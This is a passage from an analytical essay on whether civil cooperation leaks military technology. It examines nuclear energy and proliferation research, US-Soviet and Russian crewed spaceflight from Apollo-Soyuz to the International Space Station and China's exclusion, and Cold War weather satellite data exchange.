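Miller found almost the reverse. He compared "country-years", each of which is one country in one year. In country-years with a power reactor working or under construction, the chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.51 per cent, against 0.20 per cent in the others. But that difference rests on very few starts, about four in 780 country-years and eleven in 5,418. When Miller counted only working reactors, the chance was lower with a reactor (0.17 per cent) than without one (0.25 per cent).

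He then controlled for differences in wealth, industry and security. In seven of his nine main models, countries with nuclear energy programmes were less likely to seek the bomb, but the effect was not statistically significant at the 95 per cent level in any of the nine. In one of the other two, an energy programme raised the estimated odds of seeking the bomb by 40 per cent, while a basic industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

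With so few weapons programmes to study, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. His definition also leaves out research reactors, which he says belong to a different policy debate. That is reasonable when asking whether Egypt or Turkey should build power stations, but India's first nuclear device used plutonium from a research reactor. Miller and Fuhrmann can therefore both be right if research reactors and training create a proliferation risk and power stations add little to it.

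Researchers disagree even about which countries sought the bomb. Miller's main data include Australia and Egypt. In the codebook for their data set, Jo and Gartzke count neither, on the grounds that Australia took part in a British project and Egypt's ambitions never became a programme. By Miller's count, four of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside an energy programme got them (44 per cent), compared with three of the eight without one (38 per cent). Miller puts North Korea in the second group. Moving it to the first, because a foreign consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there that was never finished, changes the figures to 50 and 29 per cent and roughly triples the gap.

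### Countries that already wanted the bomb

None of these studies fully solves the selection problem. Governments may seek civil nuclear help because they want weapons, and if they do, help and weapons programmes will be correlated even if the help has no effect.

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, ten secretly want the bomb. Eight of the ten sign a civil nuclear agreement, as do 20 of the other 90. Half of the countries that want the bomb later start a weapons programme, whether or not they have signed. Four of the 28 signatories then have a programme (14 per cent), compared with one of the 72 others (1.4 per cent). To a researcher who sees only the signatures and the programmes, agreements would appear to multiply the risk by ten, although they have no effect in this example.

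Sweden's government set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, with plutonium as a by-product of electricity. But in France, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea, work on power reactors began only after the weapons programme had started. Of the countries that sought the bomb after 1954, Miller found that only Argentina already had a power reactor running when it began, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever meant to build a weapon.

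Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann found in his dissertation that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civil nuclear technology, while those that had legally renounced them were less likely. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, his later article, likewise finds that strategic interests explain suppliers' choices much better than concern about the spread of weapons does. Suppliers favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous neighbour is thus more likely to attract nuclear help, and it is also more likely to want a bomb, so the neighbour may explain both.

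Researchers try to remove these effects by controlling for military disputes, nuclear-armed rivals and alliances, and by measuring help a year or more before the outcome. Brown and Kaplow also controlled for a country's other IAEA projects, in medicine for example, to separate an interest in bombs from a general enthusiasm for nuclear science. They still found a link between fuel-cycle projects and weapons programmes, though it was weaker when they measured the projects three years before a programme began. That makes it less likely that the programmes caused the projects, but a government can want a bomb for much longer than three years before it makes the decision recorded in the data.

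Even perfect statistical controls would settle only part of the question. Civil help might make a government want the bomb, or it might help a government that already wants one to build it. Governments that already want the bomb may be more likely to seek civil help, which casts far more doubt on the first effect than on the second. A former IAEA inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons came from deposits developed with the agency's technical help. If the inspector was right, that help contributed to the weapons programme regardless of when Pakistan's leaders first wanted a bomb.

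### How reactors can hold a country back

Miller accepts that civil nuclear programmes give a state more technical capacity to build weapons. But he argues that they also bring political drawbacks that roughly offset this advantage, and that these drawbacks exist largely because governments feared the spread of the bomb and acted on that fear.

One drawback of nuclear energy for a country seeking weapons is that it attracts attention, because a country that buys reactors deals with foreign firms, runs large visible sites and usually accepts inspections. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of the assessments of countries with nuclear energy, against 52 per cent of the rest. The extra attention hardly made them more accurate overall, though, because they overestimated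 the programme in 48 per cent of the assessments of countries with nuclear energy, against 15 per cent of the rest. The declassified assessments may be unrepresentative, since governments choose which ones to release.

Countries that avoid nuclear energy can attract less notice. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could develop a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor. Iraq instead secretly worked on enriching uranium.

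The other drawback is dependence on foreign suppliers. Most power reactors run on enriched fuel from a few suppliers, who can stop delivering it. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most favoured accepting them. They expected nuclear power to produce half of the island's electricity before long, and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada told South Korea that it would get no power reactors unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Sweden had intended its energy programme to support a bomb, but found that it needed American fuel and technology, and that using them for weapons would put the energy programme at risk.

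Miller regards these as easy cases for his argument, because all three governments were friendly with Washington and had other reasons to listen to it. A carve-out that relies on the threat of cutting off civil supplies also depends on the supplier's willingness to act on that threat, even against a useful ally. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions in the 1950s. It imposed them on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other interests seemed more pressing.

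### Iran's enrichment

Iran's nuclear programme began with American help. In the 1960s the United States supplied a research reactor and weapon-grade uranium to fuel it, and work on a power reactor at Bushehr started in 1975. After the 1979 revolution Iran became an adversary, and in the late 1980s it began to pursue enrichment. Iran belongs to the NPT and has always said its purpose is peaceful.

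Iran's rivals have not believed its claim that its enrichment is peaceful, because a plant that makes reactor fuel, typically enriched to less than 5 per cent, could also enrich uranium to the 90 per cent or so that bombs need. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003. They added that its civil enrichment was continuing and could support a weapon if Iran's leaders chose to build one. Because both findings could be true, other governments were left arguing about Iran's intentions, which inspectors could not measure.

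The dispute eventually led Israel and the United States to bomb Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. By then, according to the IAEA, Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That is far above the level a power station needs, and enriching it to weapon grade would take little extra work.

### How much leaked

Civil nuclear help gave some weapons programmes materials and skills they could use. France made weapons plutonium in reactors that also produced electricity, South Africa used its energy programme to justify the enrichment plant that supplied its bombs, and India's weapons programme used a reactor supplied on a promise of peaceful use. Fuhrmann and Miller agree on this, but they disagree about whether the help made the bomb's spread more likely once outside pressure is taken into account. There have been too few weapons programmes to decide between them.

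It is harder to say how much the help added to what these countries could have done alone. India had capable physicists and its own uranium, so it might well have built a similar reactor later. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that countries with fairly modest technical skills could build enrichment centrifuges without foreign help, and that most of those that did escaped detection. For such countries, civil help may have brought the bomb years sooner rather than made it possible, though even a few years can matter a great deal to a neighbour.

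Nearly all of this evidence concerns help to third countries. Fuhrmann expected suppliers to avoid strengthening their enemies, and his statistics showed that military conflict between two states made nuclear trade between them less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union spread reactors mainly among their own allies and clients. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence of how a technology can leak from a supplier to a customer than of what happens when two military rivals work directly with each other.

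## How did the United States and Russia share crewed spaceflight while competing in military space?

Crewed spaceflight tests the civil–military split more directly than nuclear power does, because the two main rivals worked with each other and not just with their customers. The United States had a civil space agency, NASA, but the Soviet Union had no equivalent. According to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), the Soviet air force trained the cosmonauts, the Strategic Rocket Forces launched every spacecraft, and senior officials often had civil and military duties at once. NASA's formal partner, the Soviet Academy of Sciences, did not control most of this. For the first joint flight, engineers therefore also relied on a boundary within the hardware itself.

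### Two spacecraft and one docking system

President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a space cooperation agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It committed the two countries to dock an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz in 1975, which went well beyond the modest data exchanges they had agreed to in 1962. The stated purpose of the docking was to test equipment that would let one country's crew rescue the other's.

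Earlier docking systems had a probe on one spacecraft and a matching socket on the other, so one of them had to be passive. The new design was androgynous, meaning both spacecraft carried the same kind of ring and either could take the active role. The Space Review's *A history of the APAS docking system* describes it as a compromise that let the two countries dock without sharing docking hardware and without either design looking superior. Each country built its own version from one agreed set of drawings.

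A four-man Soviet team arrived at the Houston space centre in late March 1972, and the two sides agreed the basic dimensions of the docking parts within a week. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), the project's official history, describes the work using files and interviews at the centre. An American drew the capture ring and guides, a Soviet engineer drew the structural latches, and a third man checked that all the dimensions were compatible. Their four sheets of drawings needed only minor refinements over the next three years. The drawings fixed the shape of the parts that would touch, but each side absorbed the shock of contact in its own way, the Americans with hydraulic dampers and the Soviets with an electromechanical system.

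A late fault showed how useful this separation was. In the autumn of 1974, tests in California suggested that an American alignment pin could jam in an American socket and stop the two spacecraft from locking together. Technicians replaced the pins and sockets on two American docking systems that were already in Moscow for joint testing, which took four or five hours per system. The Soviets kept their original pins and sockets, because replacing them would have meant taking the mechanism apart and perhaps delaying the launch. Neither side had to redesign the other's machine, but NASA had to tell its rival exactly what was wrong with the American equipment, including the force at which the pin might stick.

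The Americans also built a docking module, a small chamber that served as an airlock between the two spacecraft. The crews needed one because Apollo's cabin held nearly pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz held ordinary air. The module was launched inside the adapter below Apollo. In orbit, Apollo turned around, docked with the module, pulled it out and carried it on its nose to meet Soyuz. Using the module also meant that neither country had to redesign its spacecraft more extensively. NASA's engineers put extra equipment for the joint flight in the module where they could, and both spacecraft flew with only minor modifications, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report*.

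Five joint working groups handled the rest: mission planning, guidance and control, docking, communications, and life support. By May 1975 the two sides had signed 133 documents. Much of this work concerned ways one spacecraft might damage the other. For example, exhaust from Apollo's thrusters could strain the solar panels on Soyuz. The Americans therefore agreed to turn the joined spacecraft with only two of Apollo's four roll jets and to shut off the forward-firing engines within two seconds of contact. Each country controlled its own spacecraft throughout, and either could order an undocking if its crew was in danger.

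Working together also made the Soviets more open about accidents. When a Soyuz launch carrying two cosmonauts failed in April 1975, the Soviets gave the American technical director full details and explained how they would prevent another failure. They were much less open about other things. They did not let Western reporters attend the launch, and officials politely told the two NASA historians who asked for help that they did not wish to discuss history.

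### What the Soviets stood to learn

American critics of Apollo–Soyuz called it a "250 million dollar handshake" and complained that it was a waste of money and would give away technology. NASA spent $214 million on the mission, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and also used a spacecraft and rocket worth $100 million left over from the Moon programme.

Senator William Proxmire, whose subcommittee oversaw NASA's budget, asked the CIA about the mission six weeks before launch. The CIA's memo on the closed hearing, *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), summarises the testimony of Carl Duckett, the agency's head of science and technology. Duckett said Apollo was far ahead of the Soviet programme, but the Soviets would gain fairly little because so much about Apollo was already public. He thought they would benefit mainly from seeing how efficiently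 NASA trained people. He also expected very few technical benefits for the United States and said the case for the mission had to be political.

Proxmire still opposed the flight. He said it put the astronauts at needless risk and offered the United States little or nothing, while the Soviets would gain more. His argument follows from Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V). If America's technical gain V is 0 and the Soviet gain W is 1, then U = −k, so the deal is a loss for any state that cares about relative gains, even if little technology leaks. Supporters had to count some other benefit in V, and they chose détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers.

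On the eve of the launch, Proxmire cited CIA data to say that there had been "some technology flow" and that future joint missions could cause more. He said the Soviets had mainly been able to observe American management and operating methods. His language was stronger than Duckett's, but the two accounts agree that the Soviets gained know-how about running a complicated project rather than equipment.

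Christopher Kraft, the director of the Houston centre, rejected the whole charge in his foreword to *The Partnership*. He argued that nobody could build an Apollo by reading a book or visiting a factory, because the work takes many small steps and people who have spent years learning to manage it. This is a good answer to the fear of stolen blueprints but a weaker one to Proxmire, since visiting engineers might pick up that management experience, and up to 200 Soviet specialists dealt directly with about 100 Americans.

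At a joint meeting on space medicine in 1972, Soviet participants showed great interest in the Apollo space suits and mentioned a pending request to buy several. The CIA's bulletin on the meeting, published by the National Security Archive (2021), noted that pressure suits might have saved the three cosmonauts who died in Soyuz 11 the year before, and that the Soviets would need a suit of this type to land on the Moon. The suits could therefore have made Soviet crews safer and the Soviet space programme more capable.

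The Congressional Research Service reported in 1980 that there was no evidence so far that technology given away in joint space projects had harmed either side. The Office of Technology Assessment reports this view and also that of other observers, who believed the Soviets had gained useful insight into command and control. The United States learned things too, and one estimate in the same study is that official exchanges supplied about 90 per cent of the scientific and technical information that Americans received from the Soviets. The Soviets, however, could read most American work in a library. In 1982 the State Department listed space among four areas of scientific exchange in which the United States gained more than its rival.

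### The 1984 intelligence estimate

By the mid-1980s American intelligence agencies were much more worried about the Soviet Union obtaining US space technology, but mostly through American allies. In a secret estimate since declassified in part, the CIA's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984), their main concern was that joint programmes with these allies, above all the planned space station, would carry controlled technology to Western Europe and Japan, where Soviet agents could obtain it more easily. The released summary does not mention Apollo–Soyuz.

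According to the estimate, the Soviets got more American space technology from openly available NASA documents and contractor studies than from any other source. Well over half of the aerospace material their intelligence services collected was unclassified. In June 1982, for instance, NASA released data on the space shuttle's surface temperatures during two flights. NASA itself estimated that this could save the Soviet Union the equivalent of $750 million in research. The agencies behind the intelligence estimate believed that the Soviets had decided in 1973–74 to copy the shuttle with some changes, after translating hundreds of American documents about it.

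Spies collected far less material, but the agencies judged that each item had a more direct effect on Soviet military programmes. Illegal trade, involving some 300 companies in 30 countries, also mattered. Several Soviet satellite systems, including the navigation system GLONASS, resembled American ones so closely that the analysts were confident the designers had at least benefited greatly from Western technology.

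The agencies called Soviet scientific cooperation with the West since the mid-1960s, particularly with the United States and France, a significant source of technology transfer, and said that the Soviets used all their technical delegations to gather intelligence. Their space example was a French-Soviet programme that had supplied components of an imaging system for a Soviet space station. French officials, however, told the Office of Technology Assessment that they briefed their scientists before meetings and sealed sensitive devices in special packaging, and that they were confident these precautions worked. But the French counted technology as sensitive only if it had a direct military application, while the American definition was much wider, so the two governments could disagree about whether the same exchange had leaked anything.

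The estimate is better evidence that leakage happened than that cooperation caused it. The agencies did not consider what would follow from having no joint programmes with allies, and they ranked joint work with the Soviets among many sources without measuring its share. A government that stopped every joint mission but kept publishing NASA's reports would have left the largest source open. The agencies also noted that Soviet designers usually chose proven technology early in a project, and that five to ten years typically passed before a newly acquired technology appeared in a weapon. Making the designers unsure whether a Western technology would arrive in time could therefore raise their costs or reduce performance, even if they eventually got it.

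### An agreement that came and went with politics

In May 1977, after the success of Apollo–Soyuz, the two governments renewed the 1972 agreement for five years. They also began planning a more ambitious mission, in which an American shuttle would visit a Soviet Salyut station. The two programmes complemented each other, since the Salyut could stay in orbit for long periods and the shuttle could ferry people and heavy supplies. Planners aimed for a first flight in 1981.

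The proposed joint mission never took place. By 1978 the White House was asking whether the United States should be seen in another spectacular joint mission while the Soviet government was abusing human rights, and officials quietly set the project aside. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. After the Polish government declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration let the space agreement expire in 1982 as part of its sanctions, and the joint working groups broke up.

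Only the lower levels of space cooperation escaped the effects of worsening relations in these years, although the National Security Archive describes space cooperation as "seemingly untouched." In 1983, American devices flew on a Soviet biological satellite carrying monkeys, and scientists went on exchanging data about Venus. The Soviet probes that left for Venus and Halley's Comet in late 1984 carried three American experiments, which had entered the project through German and Hungarian partners because there was no official agreement. The Soviet press either ignored the American part or denied it. Scientists could keep working together through the political crisis because few people noticed, but a joint crewed flight was too visible to survive it.

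Congress then passed a resolution in favour of renewed cooperation, which Reagan signed in October 1984. In April 1987, with Mikhail Gorbachev in power and arms control talks making progress, the two governments signed a new space agreement. It listed 16 projects, mainly in space science and medicine, but no joint crewed flight.

The design that limited technology leakage also made the partnership easy to leave. Apollo and Soyuz were separate machines that met for two days, and once they undocked neither country needed anything from the other. NASA officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that ending cooperation is easier than restarting it. After 1975, ending it mostly hurt scientists, which made doing so a convenient way for a president to protest.

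### Why Russia joined the space station

The International Space Station began as an American project with European, Japanese and Canadian partners. By 1993 it was over budget, and that June a proposal to cancel it failed in the House of Representatives by one vote. The Soviet Union had collapsed two years earlier, leaving Russia with the Mir station and more experience of long spaceflights than any other country, but barely enough money to pay its engineers.

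The Clinton administration hoped that bringing the Russians in would save about $2 billion and get the project finished sooner. It also wanted to give Russian rocket specialists work at home, because it feared that they would sell their skills to governments trying to build missiles. It had reason to worry, since in 1992 Russian authorities had stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea.

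The United States also used the invitation to bargain with Russia over rocket exports. A Russian firm had agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, and the United States had responded with sanctions. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the manufacturing technology and follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. NASA then agreed to pay Russia $400 million, mainly for shuttle flights to Mir and work on the new station. In December the station partners invited Russia to join.

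The United States was less afraid of what Russia might learn from the station than of what Russians might teach others if they had no station to work on, so it cooperated to keep their knowledge from spreading.

In 1994 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that Russia's larger role in the space station would save little once it counted related costs elsewhere in NASA's budget. Russia then ran short of money, and its main living module reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late. While NASA waited, it had the US Naval Research Laboratory prepare a substitute that could keep the station in orbit. The first crew, one American and two Russians, arrived that November.

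### Peaceful purposes, as each partner sees them

In January 1998, fifteen governments signed the agreement that governs the International Space Station. It establishes a civil station for "peaceful purposes", but the negotiators did not define the phrase, because the United States has long taken it to allow military activity that is not aggressive. Under Article 9, the partner that provides a part of the station decides whether a proposed use of that part is peaceful. But a partner may not use this power to deny another its share of common resources such as electricity.

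The United States can therefore approve a military experiment in its own laboratory even if Europe would refuse the same experiment in its laboratory, and the US Defense Department has flown many experiments on the station. No inspector checks the experiments. The partners could sign the clause because it lets each government keep its own definition, but for the same reason it rules out little that a partner is determined to do.

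Article 19 requires the partners to exchange the technical data and goods that the work needs, but it also guards against leaks. A supplier may mark data as export-controlled, a trade secret or classified, and the recipient may then use it only for the station and must keep it from outsiders. The partners normally share data on interfaces, integration and safety without these restrictions, while detailed design and manufacturing data gets more protection even when a partner needs it. The article puts into law the principle behind the 1972 drawings, that each side tells the other how the parts fit together and what might endanger its crew, but not how to make the parts.

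The Apollo–Soyuz docking interface outlasted the political quarrels that followed the mission. Soviet engineers developed the androgynous docking system further, and American shuttles used a Russian-made version to dock with Mir and later with the International Space Station. The same qualities that make a common interface easy to share also make it hard to keep from others, and the mechanism on China's Shenzhou spacecraft closely resembles the Soviet design.

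### Payments, seats and dependence

In 2000 Congress tried to use the station as leverage over Russia. American officials believed that Russian organisations were helping Iran to build missiles. The Iran Nonproliferation Act barred NASA from making extra payments to the Russian space agency for the station unless the president certified that Russia was working to prevent this, which the president never did.

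The law soon conflicted with NASA's need for transport. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, Soyuz was the only way to bring crews to the station for two years, and Russia's obligation to carry Americans free of charge was due to end in 2006. Although concern about Iran remained, Congress amended the law in 2005 to let NASA buy seats, and it has since extended the exception. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, and its inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had bought 70 seats for about $3.9 billion, an average of roughly $55 million each.

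The two countries depended on each other to keep the station running. The Russian segment's engines and visiting Russian cargo ships raised the station's orbit, which drag from the thin upper atmosphere slowly lowers. The American segment provided much of the Russian segment's electricity and the gyroscopes that normally hold the station steady. If either government had withdrawn, it would have put both countries' crews and investments at risk.

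This arrangement withstood two crises. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the head of the Russian space agency made repeated threats about the station's future, and in July his successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. That month the two agencies also agreed to fly each other's crew members without payment. An American flew on a Soyuz in September and a Russian on an American Dragon capsule in October, so that each country would still have someone aboard to run its segment if either spacecraft were grounded. In 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028.

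The exchange was still running at the start of 2026, when the station's crew included an American who had arrived on a Soyuz and a Russian who had arrived on a Dragon. The other partners have committed to the station until 2030, after which NASA plans to bring it down into the ocean. The United States now needs Russia less, because Dragon has carried crews since 2020 and American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit. Both countries are planning for a time after the station, but so far they have made no agreement that would tie them together in the same way.

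### China's separate station

The United States has treated China differently. In April 2011 Congress used a clause in a spending law to bar NASA from spending its money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites. The clause is known as the Wolf Amendment after its sponsor, Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA. Congress has renewed it every year.

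The law allows some cooperation. It doesn't cover multilateral meetings, and since late 2011 NASA has been allowed to pursue a bilateral project if it certifies to Congress that the work poses no risk of transferring technology or data with security implications and involves no official whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. In 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with its Chinese counterpart to keep their spacecraft at Mars from colliding. In 2023 it used the exception to let researchers it funds apply for Moon samples that a Chinese probe had brought back. These cases involved safety and scientific results, as did the easiest parts of the work with Moscow in the 1970s.

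China had shown interest in joining the International Space Station, as an official said publicly in 2007, but it built its own station instead. The first module of Tiangong reached orbit in 2021, and crews have lived there continuously since June 2022. China has since agreed to train astronauts from Pakistan. If the Wolf Amendment was meant to slow the Chinese programme, it did not slow it much, although nobody can say how much faster China would have moved with American help.

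### Fear of leakage or need for a partner?

Fear that technology would leak is the obvious explanation for why the United States treated Russia and China differently, and some evidence supports it. In 1999 a House committee found that American satellite companies had helped China make its rockets more reliable. After failed Chinese launches destroyed the companies' satellites, their engineers had joined the investigations and given advice without the required licences. The same improvements can make missiles more reliable. China's armed forces also oversee its crewed programme.

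But the Soviet armed forces ran much of theirs, and the 1984 estimate described a large, well-organised Soviet effort to collect American technology. Neither fact stopped cooperation for good. Need explains more of the record:

| American decision | Fear of leakage | Need for the partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1972 | Moderate | Political only | One joint mission |
| Inviting Russia, 1993 | Mostly about engineers leaving for other countries | High: money, Mir experience, support in Congress | A permanent partnership |
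| Paying for Soyuz seats, 2005 | High, over Iran | High: no other sure way to reach the station | Congress relaxed its own law |
| Wolf Amendment, 2011 | High | Low | Almost no contact |

The 2005 decision best separates the two explanations. Congress was still worried about Russian help to Iran, but its need for Soyuz had grown, and it gave way. The Chinese case cannot separate them, because fear was high and need was low, and either could explain the refusal. Wolf gave both reasons, saying that China would take advantage of American technology and that the United States had nothing to gain. Proxmire had said much the same about the Soviets in 1975.

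Fear still matters, partly because the same exchange can be worth more to one rival than to another. By 1993 Russia had been flying crews for more than thirty years and had much to teach, while China had sent up only three crews by 2011 and had more to learn. Russia was also hardly a rival in 1993, which made it easy to begin a partnership that later had to survive a rivalry. A government that waits until relations are bad may never get a similar chance, and it would have to need the other side much more for a partnership to begin.

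### Did working together improve relations?

Supporters have often claimed that joint missions reduce tension on Earth. In 1983 eight senators who had visited Moscow called it "a failure of world responsibility" to give up the achievements that superpower cooperation could bring. Others hoped that many small ties would make the relationship more stable, or that a grand joint mission would draw money and excitement away from space weapons.

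The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed this record in 1985 and found that space cooperation had usually grown out of good relations, with little evidence that it could produce them. In the same decade as Apollo–Soyuz, the Soviet Union began a second round of anti-satellite weapons tests, and talks to ban such weapons failed. A National Academy of Sciences study likewise found little conclusive evidence that signing or cancelling a scientific agreement had changed another country's policy. Still, relations might have been worse without the joint work.

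Cooperation in crewed spaceflight closely followed political relations in the 1970s and 1980s, but much less so after 2014. Relations became worse than they had been in 1982, when the partnership lapsed, yet this time it continued. The likely reason is that the hardware had made leaving harder. In the earlier period the two countries could undock their spacecraft and go home, but the space station depended on electricity and engines that they shared. Even so, cooperation survived only on the station, and it did not stop the war in Ukraine or make either country more willing to limit its weapons.

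In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The seven people on the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft in case debris hit the station. Nothing in the 1998 agreement prevented the test.

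## Why did weather satellites become a shared service?

The United States and the Soviet Union each launched their own weather satellites and sent each other some of the observations, so they did not need the joint engineering that Apollo–Soyuz required. The exchange began slowly and badly in the 1960s, but it became part of a worldwide service that has outlasted the Soviet Union. The American military also flew its own weather satellites, which the government did not publicly acknowledge until 1973.

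### Why forecasters need other countries' data

A forecaster starts with the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. A storm that moves at 40 km an hour covers almost 1,000 km in a day, so a three-day forecast for Moscow depends on conditions about 3,000 km away, near the edge of the Atlantic. A one-week forecast needs observations from much of the hemisphere. Ships and ground stations leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, and satellites can fill many of them.

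Before the exchange began, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, asked the Norwegian meteorologist Sverre Petterssen to report on the coming decade of atmospheric science. According to *The Weather Machine* (2019), Petterssen made it clear that national weather services would have to cooperate.

A country that withholds its weather observations can still use them, but other countries may stop sending theirs. This makes the exchange a repeated prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds. Suppose that in each exchange a weather service gains 10 from the other side's data and loses 1 by sending its own. Two services that share each gain 9 every time. A service that takes data without sending any gains 10 once, then nothing if its partner stops. If they exchange data every six hours, the service that sent nothing is worse off by the end of the day.

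It is also easy to detect when a country withholds a report, because the receiving office notices that it hasn't arrived. False data is harder to catch, but forecasters routinely compare each report with neighbouring ones and with their models' predictions, so a large falsification would stand out. A weather office therefore does much of its checking in the course of using the data, whereas the IAEA has to send inspectors to find out whether a country is keeping its nuclear promises.

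A small country could probably use other countries' weather data for some time without sharing its own, since others would hardly miss its observations. The Soviet Union covered about a sixth of the world's land, so its observations were too important to others for it to do the same.

### The 1962 agreement and the "cold line"

The Soviet government turned down early American offers of space cooperation because it wanted progress on disarmament first. Its position softened in late 1961, a shift the Office of Technology Assessment links to the Berlin crisis and the Soviet break with China. That September, Kennedy had proposed to the UN General Assembly "cooperative efforts between all nations in weather prediction and eventually in weather control" (Miller Center). In December the Assembly recommended that governments and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency,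 study how to improve forecasting and help countries use it through regional centres (*UNGA Resolution 1721 (XVI), December 20, 1961*).

In March 1962 Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggesting that the two countries launch weather satellites into complementary orbits and distribute the data. Ezell and Ezell describe a deliberate strategy behind the letter, in which technical officials would negotiate apart from summit politics and neither country would put its equipment in the other's spacecraft.

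Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed in Geneva on 8 June 1962 to exchange weather data. Each country would send data from its own experimental satellites over a dedicated link between Moscow and Washington. People called it the "cold line" to distinguish it from the emergency hot line between the two governments. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the agreement also covered measurements of the earth's magnetic field and a communications experiment.

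The negotiators worked out the details in Rome in March 1963. Paul Worthman (1963) recorded the American plan in *Lt Col Trakowski's Conference with Dr. Dryden*, a set of Air Force memos. The two sides would exchange cloud pictures of regions with few other observations, international air routes, and important weather patterns such as fronts and hurricanes. They would finish sending each picture within six hours of taking it, because older pictures would be of little use in forecasting. The Americans hoped for a full exchange in the second half of 1964. The Soviets said they had no satellite data yet but expected usable pictures by mid-1964.

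The line began to carry weather data in October 1964, but the Soviets sent no satellite pictures. When Dryden met Blagonravov in Argentina the following May, Blagonravov said that Soviet pictures were not as good as American ones and did not meet the agreed specifications. The Soviet weather service didn't want to send poor pictures that might "raise questions of the parity of the exchange", according to NASA's *Status of US-USSR bilateral negotiations* (1965). NASA suspected that the Soviets had no working weather satellite system. It planned to warn them that it might suspend the exchange of ordinary weather data until both sides had satellite data to offer.

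The first Soviet satellite data finally came over the line in August 1966, from the satellite Cosmos 122. *Russian Move Welcomed*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that American weather officials were surprised and delighted. But the Office of Technology Assessment judged the results of the early agreements disappointing, because Soviet weather data arrived late and was poorer than the Americans had expected.

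NASA's plan to suspend the exchange shows both the strength and the weakness of reciprocity. NASA could see at once that the Soviets had not delivered, and it had something to withhold. But if the Soviets had no working satellite, threatening to suspend the exchange could not produce pictures. If Blagonravov was telling the truth, concern about relative standing also made the delay worse, because his government preferred sending nothing to showing that its cameras were inferior.

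### A worldwide exchange

In 1963 the WMO's members founded the World Weather Watch, which collects observations from ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites and distributes them to national weather services. The historian Angelina Callahan argues in *Weather Satellites and the Ethos of Global Collaboration in the Cold War* (2014) that the cold line gave this system its political basis. The WMO put world centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, so both superpowers had a prominent place in the system.

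The United States also let people anywhere receive and use the pictures from its civil weather satellites. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, which reproduces testimony to the US Senate, describes this as an exchange in which the Americans received other countries' weather data in return. Open access made the system hard to use as a reward or punishment, because countries could benefit without a special agreement with Washington.

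In the 1990s the main threat to free exchange was commercial. Some European weather services sold data to help cover their costs, while the United States gave its data away. The Europeans feared that private firms would use free data to undercut them. The WMO settled the dispute in 1995 with Resolution 40. Members agreed to provide "essential" data without charge or discrimination, but could attach conditions to the commercial re-export of "additional" data. In 2021 they replaced the resolution with a broader policy, under which members must share "core" data freely and should share "recommended" data.

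The WMO cannot force a government to send its observations, and these rules do not require armed forces to hand over everything they collect. Weather services meet the obligation mainly because each wants the others to keep sending data.

### The secret weather satellites

The operators of American spy satellites needed weather forecasts more urgently than most civilians did. Each Corona satellite carried limited film, and every picture of clouds wasted some of it. In 1961 the US government assigned NASA to develop one weather satellite system for civil and military users. Joseph Charyk, who ran the secret National Reconnaissance Office, doubted that NASA would deliver in time. He also objected on security grounds, because NASA's system was supposed to support international data exchange and his spy programme depended on secrecy.

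Charyk therefore started his own programme, which later became the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP). R. Cargill Hall (2001), in *A History of the Military Polar Orbiting Meteorological Satellite Program*, describes it as a supposedly temporary project that soon outperformed the civil one. Its first successful launch was on 23 August 1962, eleven weeks after the Geneva agreement. The satellite photographed the Soviet Union at noon each day. In October, its pictures of the Caribbean helped American reconnaissance aircraft during the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis also interrupted the talks between Dryden and Blagonravov.

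Hall estimates that without weather forecasts, only 38 to 40 per cent of spy satellite pictures would have been free of cloud. Military weather satellites helped raise the share to 50 to 60 per cent in 1963–64, so the same amount of film yielded at least a quarter more clear pictures, and perhaps half as many again. Results had improved further by the late 1970s.

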